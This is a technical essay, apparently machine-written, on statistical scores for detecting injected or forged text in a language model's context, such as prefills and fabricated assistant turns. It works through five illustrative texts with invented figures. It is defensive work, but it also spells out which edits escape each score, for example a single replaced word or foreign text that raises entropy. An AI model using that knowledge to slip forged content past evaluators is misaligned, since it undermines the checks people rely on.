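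**The mean of the least likely k per cent.** Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced this score in 2023 as Min-K% Prob, to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. They reasoned that a text the model has never seen tends to contain a few words with very low probabilities, while a text it was trained on is less likely to. Written as a surprisal, the score is

score = (1 / |E|) × (sum of sᵢ for every i in E)

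where *E* contains the k% of tokens with the highest surprisal. Shi and colleagues used k = 20 and looked for low scores, as a sign of training data. An evaluator of injected text looks for high ones.

The published k of 20% is too large for finding a single edited word. Suppose the 40 least likely tokens in the model's own 200-token sample account for 56 of its 60 nats, an average of 1.40 nats per token. The edit adds a 14-nat token to this group and displaces one of about 0.4 nats, raising the average by 24% to 1.74. The ordinary mean rises by almost as much, 23%, because the 40 tokens already accounted for nearly all the surprisal. With k = 1%, the score averages only two tokens. If their surprisals are 6 and 4.5 nats before the edit and 14 and 6 after it, the score rises from 5.25 to 10.

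Detecting training data also has a different purpose from detecting off-policy text. A model may have memorized a famous speech and give low surprisal to every word after the opening, though it would never recite the speech in an answer about tax. The low surprisal correctly suggests that the speech was in the training data, but the speech is still off-policy in that answer, and only its first few tokens have the high surprisal that shows this.

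Scoring by the worst sliding window, mentioned above, falls between scoring by the maximum and scoring by the mean. A window of one token gives the worst-token surprisal, and a window as long as the text gives the mean. The method is most useful for a short foreign passage in a long text, such as the 10-token handwritten line inside a 2,000-token transcript. The line moves the transcript's mean by only half a standard deviation, and its least likely token has a surprisal of 5 nats, which is below the median maximum for genuine text of that length. But the line's 10 tokens total 20 nats, and under the exponential assumption fewer than 2% of genuine transcripts would contain a 10-token window with a total that high.

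A 20-token window over the same line would total about 23 nats, and that limit would rise from 2% to 23%. An evaluator who doesn't know how long the foreign passage is could try several window widths, but this would create more chances for a false alarm. The independence assumption is also more doubtful for windows than for single tokens, because surprising tokens tend to come in runs.

### Vetoes in reinforcement learning

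Some reinforcement-learning software filters answers by their single worst token as well as by sums and means. verl used to have an option for this, called a veto, which was off by default. An older description, nano-verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling*, gives the simplest form of the rule, which rejects the whole answer if the ratio ρ for any token falls below a threshold, typically between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. The veto was meant to stop a token with nearly zero probability from causing a destructive update to the model.

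A later edit to verl's documentation, *docs: fix token veto mechanism*, reversed the rule so that it rejected answers with an "absolute ratio" above a threshold of 100 to 10,000. A ratio of probabilities is never negative, so taking its absolute value changes nothing, and the formula would have rejected answers only for tokens that had become more likely. But the same page gave tokens "10,000x less likely" as its example. The edit was presumably meant to cover both directions, as XTuner, another training library, does explicitly with a lower and an upper threshold.

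verl's current documentation no longer includes the veto. In its place are filters based on a maximum, and the code in verl's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025) shows how they work. One of them, seq_max_k2, computes ½(ln ρ)² for each token in an answer, takes the largest value and discards the answer if it exceeds a threshold. Li recommends it for isolating spikes in a single token when the rest of the answer is clean. At the example threshold of 2.5, it discards an answer as soon as one token's probability has changed by a factor of more than 9.4 in either direction. The old veto, at 10⁻⁴, waited for a 10,000-fold drop.

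The other filter, seq_max_k3, uses ρ − ln ρ − 1. With the same threshold, it would allow a 32-fold fall in a token's probability but only a 5-fold rise. A filter that measures only falls would match worst-token surprisal most closely. A table in Li's usage guide lists one, seq_max_k1, but the code doesn't accept it.

All these filters use probability ratios, which makes them much less sensitive to rare words. If the model generates an invented surname with a surprisal of 8.5 nats and the updated model gives it the same surprisal, the ratio is 1 and the filter doesn't affect it.

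### Trust Region Masking

The most developed argument for using a maximum comes from the author of verl's documentation and six co-authors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compare μ and π, the generating and current versions of the model. At each position they compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

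Dₜ = sum over every token v in the vocabulary of μ(v) × ln(μ(v) / π(v))

If the largest Dₜ in an answer exceeds a threshold δ, training ignores the whole answer. The paper argues that removing only the token over the threshold would not be enough, because the error builds up over the sequence.

They argue against using only an average because it can hide a rare but large divergence. If the two versions agree everywhere except in one context, where the divergence is 1, and that context occurs with probability *p*, then the expected total divergence over an answer is *p*. This can be arbitrarily close to zero, while the maximum stays at 1.

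They also prove limits on how misleading the training objective can be, all of which depend on the maximum. The limits are loose, though. In their example with 4,096 tokens, they call an older limit of 1,677 vacuous because the reward can't exceed 1, but their best limit, 4.1, is also above 1.

The experiments are a better reason to take the method seriously, though they cover one model (Qwen3-8B-Base) and one mathematics test. Training was stable with a cap of either 0.05 on the maximum divergence or 0.001 on the average. Looser caps of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked when combined.

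The same combination works on the five texts. The length-adjusted threshold on the mean flags two of the three texts that contain foreign tokens. It misses the edited sample, which the 1% level for the maximum catches. An evaluator who flags a text if it fails either test would catch all three and pass the genuine sample. The combined false-positive rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates.

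Trust Region Masking has the length problem too. If each token has a chance *p* of exceeding the threshold, an answer of *T* tokens is kept with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With *p* = 0.001, the probability is 82% at 200 tokens and 14% at 2,000. Li and colleagues worry that this penalises long reasoning, so they offer versions that average over the tokens. Those versions remove most of the length effect but are less sensitive to a single bad token.

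Dₜ compares two whole distributions, and the token that appears at position *t* isn't in the formula. If someone replaces a word with one to which both versions assign the same very low probability, Dₜ can be zero there. The method would then pass the edited sample, so it can't replace worst-token surprisal. It could be useful when a second open-weight model with the same vocabulary generated the injected text, since the evaluator could then find the positions where the two models' distributions differ most.

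### Numerical noise

A very high surprisal can also be a computing artefact. Programs that run the same weights should give the same text the same probabilities, but differences in implementation can make the probabilities differ (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*).

The basic cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different results. Li and colleagues also list differences in number formats and in the low-level code that computes attention as causes.

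Most of these errors are tiny, but mixture-of-experts models can magnify them. These models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can decide which one the model uses, and the output probabilities can jump. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a token that has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in another. They give the ratio as about 900, though by their own definition it would be 1/900.

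If that happened to one token of the greedy answer, that token's surprisal would rise from 0.1 to 6.9 nats. The answer's mean would rise only from 0.08 to 0.11, so it would still be the most natural of the five texts. Its worst-token surprisal would rise from 0.9 to 6.9, higher than that of the model's own sample. The 21.7-nat guarantee would also no longer strictly apply, because it requires the scoring and sampling programs to give each token the same probability.

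Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They generated 1,000 completions of one prompt with a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero. The software always takes the most likely token at that setting, so the completions should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. The main cause was that the order of the additions depended on how many requests the server was handling at once. In a separate training run, the average KL divergence between the program that generated text and the program that trained the model stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. An error of that size is negligible next to a mean surprisal of 0.30, but an average is a poor guide to the error on the worst token.

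He and colleagues then rewrote the operations so that their order no longer depended on the load, which made generation slower. All 1,000 completions were identical, and when they also made the training program match the generating program bit for bit, the divergence was exactly zero. A setup like this gives an evaluator repeatable scores, and a surprisal of 14 nats then reflects the probability the software actually samples from. It doesn't solve the problems caused by rare names or long texts.

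Without such a setup, an evaluator can rescore a flagged text in a different program or at a different batch size. If the spike disappears, it was probably noise. Calibration samples should go through the same scoring program as the injected text, so that the threshold allows for the noise.

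## Comparing the score with the model's own samples

A text can have high surprisal because someone else wrote it, or because the task allowed many good answers. The prompt "1, 2, 3," leads almost inevitably to "4, 5, 6", while a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist has many good answers. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives both examples and calls this difficulty the capybara problem.

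Their detector doesn't have the prompt. An evaluator of injected text normally does, which removes part of the problem, because "capybara" is an expected word once the user has asked for a story about one. But the story still needs a name, a discovery and a plot, and each of these free choices adds surprisal even when the model wrote the story itself. Suppose a model's own stories average 1.5 nats per token and its own arithmetic averages 0.05. A threshold of 0.45 would flag every long story and pass a forged calculation at 0.40, even though that is eight times the average for the model's own arithmetic.

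The evaluator therefore needs a baseline, meaning an estimate of what the model's own text would score in the same place.

### Subtracting the entropy

The entropy of a position is the surprisal its token would have on average if the model sampled it:

Hᵢ = −(sum over every token v of q(v) × ln q(v))

Excess surprisal is a token's surprisal minus the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, sᵢ − Hᵢ. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. When the model picks an invoice number evenly among 1,000 tokens, surprisal and entropy are both 6.9 nats, so the excess is zero.

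When the model samples its own text, excess surprisal averages zero at every position, whatever came before. The total should therefore be near zero for a story and a calculation alike. How far a genuine total strays depends on the variance of the surprisal at each position:

λᵢ² = (sum over every token v of q(v) × (ln q(v))²) − Hᵢ²

Dividing the total excess by its standard deviation gives a standardised score:

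z = (sum of sᵢ − Hᵢ) / √(sum of λᵢ²)

The forward pass that yields the surprisals also yields the entropies and variances. However, calculating the entropies and variances requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and some software returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. For proprietary models, *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing part of the distribution.

For the five texts, assume a variance of 1.5 per token for the handwritten line and 0.5 for the rest:

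| Text | Summed surprisal (nats) | Summed entropy (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) | z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The model's own sample | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Short handwritten line | 20 | 10 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Another model's transcript | 1,000 | 700 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| Own sample with one word replaced | 73.7 | 60 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Greedy answer | 16 | 40 | 10 | −2.4 |

The greedy answer looked the most natural by sum, mean and maximum, but now it stands out for being too likely. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 200 tosses is all heads, yet almost every real run has around 20 tails. Similarly, a model that samples 200 tokens will pick some unlikely ones, and the greedy answer has none. An evaluator who flags any text with a z above 2.33 or below −2.33 would catch the greedy answer and the two wholly foreign texts, with a false-positive rate of about 2%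 if z is roughly normal.

The score misses the edited sample because its one foreign word adds 13.7 nats, while genuine 200-token samples already vary with a standard deviation of 10 nats. In a 50-token text the same word would give a z of 2.7, and the evaluator would flag it. For longer texts, the evaluator could also look at the largest excess surprisal of any single token. Like the worst-token score, this would catch a single foreign word, but it would not flag invoice numbers or invented surnames.

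### Fast-DetectGPT

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this score with the opposite sign to detect machine-written text. An earlier detector, DetectGPT, makes about a hundred slightly altered versions of a passage and runs the scoring model on each. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the passage fixed and draws 10,000 alternative tokens at every position from the distributions the model has already computed. Summing over the whole vocabulary instead of sampling, as in the formulas above, gives almost identical accuracy and is about 10% faster. On the same detection runs, DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds and Fast-DetectGPT took 233.

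The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. Averaged over five source models and three datasets, entropy alone scored 0.50, which is no better than chance, and mean log-probability alone scored 0.87. The standardised combination, which uses entropy as a baseline for log-probability, scored 0.99.

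In Bao and colleagues' experiments, machine text typically scored around 3 and human text around 0. With the sign convention used here, machine text would score near −3. This is puzzling because a model's own samples should average zero. One probable cause is sampling settings that avoid unlikely tokens, such as the temperature of 0.8 they used for ChatGPT and GPT-4. These settings shift the score in the same direction as greedy decoding.

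Human text can also score near zero, because pretraining trains a model to predict human writing. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the average log-probability of human text will be close to the value expected under those probabilities. A *z* near zero therefore doesn't show that the model wrote the text. With a base model (one that has had only this pretraining), an ordinary newspaper paragraph may score the same as the model's own output. Chat training narrows the range of text the model produces, which should make human writing easier to distinguish from the model's.

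### Typical text and degenerate text

The theory behind the two-sided test comes from *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024). The paper proves, without assuming that tokens are independent, that the mean surprisal and mean entropy of a model's own text almost certainly converge as the text gets longer. It calls the texts for which the two are close the typical set, and shows that this set is a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts.

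They also derive a bound for texts of finite length. The chance that |z| exceeds a value *a* is at most 1/a², so a threshold of 10 keeps the false-positive rate to at most 1%. Under the normal approximation, a threshold of only 2.6 gives the same rate. Even the other model's transcript has a |z| just under 10, so the looser bound would not flag it.

The argument for this bound is informal because it treats the entropies and variances as fixed, although they depend on the tokens the model samples. A model that sampled until its running score was high and then predicted every later token with certainty would keep its high score and could break the bound. Real models don't behave quite like that, but earlier surprising tokens do affect their later entropy, so calibrating the threshold on real samples is safer.

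Unnatural text can also have low surprisal. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) criticises a common way to evaluate diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel. Researchers generate samples from such a model and compute their perplexity under a fixed scorer, usually GPT-2 Large. A model would get the best score by producing the scorer's most likely sequence every time.

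To show how bad the problem is, Franca and Tong built generators that need no training. One generator lists the 400 most common tokens in a corpus of web text, in order of frequency, and repeats the list until it reaches 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity was 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model, and close to the 17.1 of real web text. Cycles of other lengths scored between 4.7 and 7.1, far better than real text. On a corpus of shorter texts, a 64-token cycle scored 29.4, while real text scored 56.9.

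The likely reason is that once the list begins to repeat, the scorer can predict each token by copying from the previous cycle. If the repeated tokens have almost no surprisal, the first pass through the 400 tokens must have averaged about 7.6 nats per token to produce the overall figure.

Subtracting the entropy wouldn't expose the repeats. Once the scorer picks up the loop, it gives the next token a probability near one, so surprisal and entropy are both near zero and the repeated text looks typical. A sliding window over the first pass is more likely to expose the repeats, and so is reading the text. Three of the four language-model judges that Franca and Tong tried ranked all the untrained generators below every trained one.

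They also consider subtracting the generator's entropy over complete texts, but no realistic number of samples is enough to estimate it accurately. A per-position approximation is easy to compute, but a generator can exploit it by copying the first half of its text into the second half. The entropy in *z* is the scorer's own at each position, so it doesn't have to be estimated, but it also fails when text is repeated.

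### Sampling from the same context

An evaluator can also measure the baseline directly, by letting the model write in the place where the injected text stands:

1. Cut the conversation just before the injected text.
2. Sample *m* continuations from that point with the stated sampling settings.
3. Cut the samples to the length of the injected text, in tokens.
4. Score them all with the same program and the same aggregator.
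5. Count the samples that score at least as high as the injected text. If there are *k*, report (k + 1)/(m + 1).

If the injected text were another sample from the model, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The reported fraction would then be 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. This holds for any aggregator and doesn't require a normal distribution or independent tokens. To catch text that is too likely, the evaluator also checks the bottom of the ranking, which doubles the false-positive rate.

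Suppose the model's own text in these contexts averages 0.30 nats per token with a variance of 0.5, as before, and the evaluator draws 99 samples. When ranked against these samples from highest to lowest summed surprisal, the handwritten line and the other model's transcript each come first of 100, and the greedy answer comes last. The edited sample comes about ninth, because roughly 8.5% of genuine samples exceed its 73.7 nats. It would almost certainly come first if ranked by worst-token surprisal.

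Rank doesn't distinguish a text that is slightly beyond all the samples from one that is far beyond them, so the evaluator can also report how many standard deviations the text's score is from the samples' average. This distance is 7.6 for the handwritten line and 12.6 for the transcript.

Some samples will end before they reach the required length. Dropping them limits the comparison to the model's longer answers. If 95 of 99 samples stop before 200 tokens, that alone suggests a 200-token answer is unusual in that context.

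Generating the samples takes most of the compute. For a 200-token text, 99 samples of the same length total 19,800 tokens, and for a 2,000-token text they total 198,000. The samples share their context, so the software can process it once and reuse the result. An evaluator comparing many candidate prefills for the same opening can also reuse the samples, so the method takes little compute per prefill.

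Comparing the score with the model's own samples works less well for a fabricated conversation with many assistant turns, because each turn follows a different context and needs its own samples. With ten turns, the evaluator has to test each at the 0.5% level to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The smallest p-value that 99 samples can give is 1%, so each turn would need 199 samples. For 200-token turns, that is 398,000 tokens in total.

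Choosing the context is a harder problem. Suppose the first forged turn is in pirate dialect. If the evaluator leaves it in place when ranking the second, the model may continue in pirate dialect, and a second pirate turn will rank as normal among its samples. The evaluator could instead replace the first turn with one the model wrote itself, but the user's next message replied to the forged turn and may no longer make sense. Someone would have to rewrite the user's side too, and the resulting conversation would no longer be the one under test.

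### Dividing by a reference model's likelihood

A reference model offers a different comparison. Let P(x) be the probability that the evaluated model gives a text and R(x) the probability that the reference gives it. Then

L = ln(R(x) / P(x))

is the text's summed surprisal under the evaluated model minus its summed surprisal under the reference. A high value means that the reference predicts the text better.

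This score comes with a simple guarantee. Suppose the evaluated model samples a text and the evaluator computes R(x)/P(x). The average of that ratio over all the texts the model could produce is

sum of P(x) × R(x)/P(x) = sum of R(x) ≤ 1

because the reference's probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The ratio is never negative. If it reached e^s more often than e⁻ˢ of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 1. Therefore

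P(L ≥ s) ≤ e⁻ˢ

The bound holds for texts of any length and for any reference that the evaluator chose without looking at the text. A threshold of 4.6 nats keeps the false-positive rate to at most 1%, whereas the comparable guarantee for worst-token surprisal needed 21.7 nats on a 200-token text. The bound also covers the highest value that L reaches at any point in the text, so an evaluator can use that maximum to keep the evidence from a foreign opening even if natural prose later lowers L. Like the worst-token guarantee, the bound assumes that sampling and scoring use the same probabilities.

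Suppose the reference is the evaluated chat model's base model, which has the same vocabulary but writes less like an assistant. If the handwritten line has a total surprisal of 12 nats under the base model, L is 20 − 12 = 8, which the chat model's own text would reach at most once in about 3,000 samples. If the other model's transcript has a total of 850 nats, L is 1,000 − 850 = 150.

The base model predicts the chat model's own sample less well, with a total of, say, 75 nats against the chat model's 60, so L is −15. This is normal, because log-ratios on a model's own text tend to drift downwards with length, as they do in reinforcement learning. The drift makes false alarms less likely, but it can also hide small edits. If the base model assigns the replacement word 8 nats, its total for the edited sample is 82.7 and L is −9. The word adds 6 nats of evidence, but the rest of the text outweighs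 it, so L stays negative.

An evaluator who suspects a single changed word can use a reference that copies the evaluated model everywhere except at one randomly chosen position, where it uses the base model. The ratio is then an average over positions, to which the edited word contributes e⁶/200, or about 2. A test at the 1% level requires a ratio of at least 100. The edited word could reach that threshold on its own only if its surprisal under the base model were about 4 nats or less.

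The choice of reference determines what the score can detect. If the reference is the model that wrote the injected text, no other test with the same false-positive rate catches more of that model's texts. A reference that shares the evaluated model's weaknesses is much less useful. For example, random tokens may be equally improbable under both models, which puts L near zero. A low L therefore isn't evidence that a text is natural, though a high L is still good evidence that it is off-policy.

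### Binoculars

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built to solve the capybara problem, also uses two models. It divides the text's mean surprisal under the first model by the log cross-perplexity, which at each position is the average surprisal that the first model would give to a token sampled from the second. This isn't a likelihood ratio, because the token that actually appears affects the denominator only as context for later positions.

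If the two models were the same, the score would be mean surprisal divided by mean entropy. This ratio is 1.0 for the model's own sample, 2.0 for the handwritten line, 1.43 for the transcript, 1.23 for the edited sample and 0.4 for the greedy answer. Like the mean, it does not account for length.

Hans and colleagues computed Binoculars scores with two versions of Falcon, one with instruction training and one without. GPT-4's capybara text had a higher perplexity than the average for human writing, but its Binoculars score of 0.73 was below the 0.901 threshold, so it was correctly classified as machine-written. Random tokens averaged about 1.35 and human text about 1, so Binoculars may handle gibberish better than a likelihood ratio does. The United States Constitution scored 0.76 and was misclassified as machine-written because the models had largely memorised it. The e⁻ˢ guarantee doesn't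 apply to any of these scores.

Researchers still use both detectors as baselines. *SPADE* (2026) runs them with three pairs of models, from the Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. *CrisisFake* (2026) describes an implementation of Binoculars that averages surprisal over the scored positions but cross-perplexity over every non-padding position, including special tokens. An evaluator who adapts such code for injected text should take both averages over the same tokens, especially when the text is only a few words long.

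### All the scores on the five texts

The last row of the table uses the base model as the reference and assumes that it gives the greedy answer 26 nats.

| Score | Own sample | Handwritten line | Other model's transcript | One word replaced | Greedy answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summed surprisal (nats) | 60 | 20 | 1,000 | 73.7 | 16 |
| Mean surprisal (nats) | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
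| Worst-token surprisal (nats) | 6 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 0.9 |
| Standardised excess, z | 0 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 1.4 | −2.4 |
| Mean surprisal / mean entropy | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| Rank by sum, with 99 own samples | about 50th | 1st | 1st | about 9th | 100th |
| Log-ratio to the base model (nats) | −15 | 8 | 150 | −9 | −10 |

The standardised score and the rank both separate the greedy answer and the two wholly foreign texts from the genuine sample, but neither detects the replaced word. The log-ratio detects only the wholly foreign texts. Worst-token surprisal is still the best score for detecting the replaced word, so an evaluator who wants to detect all four unusual texts needs at least two scores.

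### Foreign text changes the entropy

The model computes each position's entropy after reading the injected tokens before it, so foreign text can change the entropy baseline as well as the score. The five texts give only a hint of this weakness.

Researchers found that the entropy of a chat model's predictions was three to four times lower on text it had generated itself than on text from elsewhere, across several model families and sizes. The drop occurred mainly in the assistant's role and was larger under the default assistant persona than under other characters set by a system prompt. It depended on post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training on fixed data were enough to produce some of it, even though neither trains the model on text it generates during training.

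To see how one token affects the next prediction, the researchers took a fixed context with entropy *H*, appended a single token with surprisal *S*, and measured the new entropy H′. They repeated this with tokens of many different ranks, and the results fitted a line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Multiplying through by *H* shows that each nat of excess surprisal raises the next position's entropy by about *a* nats. The slope *a* was similar for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in chat format, for the same model reading web text without the format, and for its base model. The intercept β was close to zero in the last two cases and strongly negative in chat format. So in chat format, entropy tends to fall after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected, and a more surprising token counteracts this fall.

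The link between surprise and output entropy appears to be causal. The model's internal activations represent how surprising the latest token was, and when the researchers pushed this representation towards higher values, output entropy rose. Changing a similar representation of entropy itself had little effect.

The line describes only the position immediately after the new token, but another experiment found a longer effect. The researchers made the model start its answer with a few words such as "Haggis is", after the user had asked either about haggis or for any food the model could think of. Over tokens 6 to 300, the chat model's entropy was higher when the inserted words, rather than the user, had set the topic. This held in all eight subject areas. One sentence of the write-up states the opposite, but the figure, abstract and discussion all support this direction. The base model showed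 the reverse, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a topic that would otherwise have stayed open. The prompts were short and simple, and the models were much less capable than frontier models, so the size of the effect in long agent transcripts is unknown.

### What subtracting entropy can hide

The gap between an injected text and the model's own samples has two parts:

(summed surprisal − own samples' average) = (summed entropy − own samples' average) + total excess surprisal

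Only the second part counts towards *z*. With the model's own text at 0.30 nats per token, the five texts divide up as follows:

| Text | Gap from own samples (nats) | From changed entropy | From excess surprisal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model's own sample | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short handwritten line | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Another model's transcript | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Own sample with one word replaced | 13.7 | 0 | 13.7 |
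| Greedy answer | −44 | −20 | −24 |

The handwritten line is 7.6 standard deviations above the model's own openings but has a *z* of only 2.6. Part of the difference comes from the line's 7 nats of extra entropy, and the rest from its higher variance. Unusually predictable text can instead lower the entropy of later positions, which makes the greedy answer look less extreme too. Its *z* is −2.4, though it is 4.4 standard deviations below the model's samples.

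The loss can be much larger. Suppose a foreign text of 200 tokens has a mean surprisal of 1.1 nats and raises the model's entropy from 0.30 to 1.0 nats per token, in line with the measured ratio. Its total surprisal of 220 nats is 16 standard deviations above the model's own average of 60. Its excess surprisal is only 20 nats, and if the variance per token has also risen to 1.5, *z* is 1.2. The evaluator would pass a text that the model would almost never write, because the model's entropy, which the score subtracts from the surprisal, rises after the first few foreign words.

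Entropy can also be high along the handwritten line because the model's own continuation would be just as uncertain at that point, and subtracting the entropy would then be right. The entropy at the first injected token can help distinguish this case from one where the injection raised the entropy, since no injected text comes before that token. If the entropy starts low and climbs over the next few tokens, the injected text is probably responsible. Comparing the entropy along the injected text with the entropy along the model's own samples from the same context gives stronger evidence.

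Even the model's own samples at later forged turns in a conversation follow earlier forged text, which may raise their entropy too.

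## Sampling temperature and truncated sampling

Text-generation software usually adjusts a model's probabilities before it picks a token. "The model's own text" therefore means text sampled from the model with particular settings. The same sentence can be ordinary at one setting and impossible at another, so an evaluator must choose which version of the probabilities to use for scoring.

### How temperature changes surprisal

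To sample at temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1 again. A token with surprisal *s* under the model's unadjusted probabilities then has a surprisal of

s_T = s/T + ln(sum over every token v of q(v)^(1/T))

At T = 1, the sum is 1 and nothing changes. When T is below 1, the first term grows, while the second is zero or negative. How much the second term offsets this growth depends on the rest of the distribution.

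In the earlier example, the model picks the invoice number evenly from 1,000 tokens, and an even choice stays even at any temperature. At T = 0.5 the first term doubles from 6.91 to 13.82 nats, but the sum is 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001, whose logarithm is −6.91, so the surprisal is still 6.91. The surprisal rises for a token with a probability of 1% when a single alternative has the other 99%. Its first term doubles from 4.61 to 9.21 nats, and the sum is 0.9802, whose logarithm lowers the surprisal by only 0.02, to 9.19.

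| Temperature | Invoice number (nats) | 1% token beside a 99% token (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6.91 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 4.61 |
| 0.7 | 6.91 | 6.57 |
| 0.5 | 6.91 | 9.19 |
| 0.2 | 6.91 | 22.98 |

The ranking reverses at about T = 0.67. A worst-token score would select the harmless invoice number at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 it would select the 1% token, which appears where another token is much more likely. Subtracting the entropy gives the second ranking even at T = 1, because the excess surprisal is 0 for the invoice number and 4.55 for the 1% token.

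Rescaling a token's log-probability to another temperature requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats storing all of them as impractical, so it logs only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and estimates the rest. With this approximation, its training method matched the version that uses full distributions in every setting tested.

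A list of 128 tokens is usually enough for rescaling below T = 1, where the exponent shrinks the missing probabilities. It fails on flat distributions. With 128 of the 1,000 invoice numbers, the formula gives 4.85 nats at T = 0.5 instead of 6.91. Above T = 1, the list can fail badly. If 100,000 unlisted tokens evenly share 2% of the probability, they add about 45 to the sum at T = 2, while the 128 listed tokens can add at most about 11.

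### Temperature zero

As *T* approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1 and every other token's approaches 0. The greedy answer looks too predictable in a two-sided test at *T* = 1, but in this limit its total surprisal is 0 and every other text's is infinite. A text that differs from the greedy answer by one comma therefore gets the same score as a page of random characters. For a model that runs at temperature 0, the share of tokens that were not the model's top choice is more informative.

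Software has to avoid dividing by zero at temperature 0. When every request in a batch is greedy, vLLM's sampling code skips the temperature step, and in a mixed batch it gives the greedy requests a temperature of 1. The log-probabilities it returns therefore stay finite. A greedy token with a probability of 0.4 has a surprisal of 0.92 nats, although the software was certain to choose it.

### Text sampled at one temperature and scored at another

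Suppose a model chooses between a 90% token and a 10% token at each of 200 positions. These are the average totals for text it samples at two temperatures:

| | Scored at T = 1 | Scored at T = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sampled at T = 1 | 65 nats | 90 nats |
| Sampled at T = 0.5 | 26 nats | 13 nats |

At T = 1 the text contains about 20 of the less likely tokens. At T = 0.5 the probability of each such token drops to 1.2%, so the text contains two or three. An evaluator who scores at T = 0.5 expects a total surprisal of 13 nats with a standard deviation of 6.8, and the surprisal of a text sampled at T = 1 is about 11 standard deviations higher. The evaluator would flag the text as foreign even though the same weights generated it.

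In the opposite mismatch, the text sampled at T = 0.5 is scored at T = 1. Its score is about 4 standard deviations below average, so a test that flags only high scores would miss it.

An evaluator who has some of the model's own text but doesn't know the sampling temperature can score the text at several temperatures. The total tends to be lowest near the temperature the software used to generate the text.

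### Top-k, top-p and related rules

Many samplers also remove unlikely tokens altogether. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines four common rules, which treat the two example tokens very differently:

| Rule, with an example setting | Tokens it keeps | Invoice numbers kept | 1% token beside a 99% token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 20 | The k most likely | 20 of 1,000 | Kept |
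| Top-p, p = 0.95 | The smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p | 950 of 1,000 | Excluded |
| Min-p, 0.1 | Those at least 0.1 times as likely as the top token | All 1,000 | Excluded |
| ε-sampling, ε = 0.002 | Those with a probability above ε | None | Kept |

In the last row no invoice number survives, so a sampler would need a fallback such as keeping the top token.

The sampler then divides the remaining probabilities by their total. With top-p at 0.95, this lowers the surprisal of a surviving token by at most 0.05 nats. With top-k at 20, it lowers the surprisal of a surviving invoice number from 6.9 to 3.0 nats. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) gives the rule as a formula but swaps its two cases, so code copied from it would remove the tokens it should keep.

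The order of the steps also matters. vLLM applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, T is 0.5 and top-p is 0.95. After the temperature step, the top token has 99.2%, so top-p excludes the other two. A program that truncated first would keep the 8% token, which would have a surprisal of 4.85 nats after the temperature step.

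According to *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026), researchers introduced top-p (nucleus) sampling because the unlikely tail of a model's distribution is unreliable and sampling from it degrades the text. Later work described truncation as "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the tokens that belong in a cleaner distribution. If that is right, the difference between a surprisal of 12 and 14 nats may be mostly noise, and whether the token belongs in the distribution at all matters more. But truncation rules differ in which tokens they exclude, so an exclusion is evidence about the sampler as much as about the model.

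### Infinite surprisal and its remedies

Because an excluded token has a probability of zero, a single one makes the sum, the mean and the maximum infinite. (The 99th percentile stays finite as long as fewer than 1% of the tokens are excluded.)

Tokens that truncated sampling would exclude are common in text from any other source, including the same model sampled without truncation. If top-p removes 1% of the probability on average, about 87% of untruncated 200-token samples will contain at least one excluded token, and practically all 2,000-token samples will.

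An evaluator can respond in three ways: score the text with the untruncated distribution, count the excluded tokens, or give each one a fixed large surprisal, which amounts to a floor under its log-probability. Here are the five texts with invented counts for top-p at 0.95, ignoring the small change to surviving tokens:

| Text | Excluded tokens | Share of tokens | Mean, untruncated (nats) | Mean, 20 nats per excluded token | Mean, 100 nats per excluded token |
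|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The model's own sample | 2 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Short handwritten line | 3 | 30% | 2.0 | 6.75 | 30.75 |
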